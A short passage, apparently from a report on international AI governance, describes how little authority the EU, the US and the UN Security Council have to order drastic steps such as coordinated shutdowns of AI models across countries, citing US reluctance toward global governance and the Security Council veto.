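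The more drastic measures that Gruetzemacher describes, such as simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, would need much more authority than any of these bodies has. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model, but only within the EU market. The United States has resisted giving an international body this kind of power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, welcomed the talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders to governments when it finds a threat to international peace, but either the United States or China can veto them.
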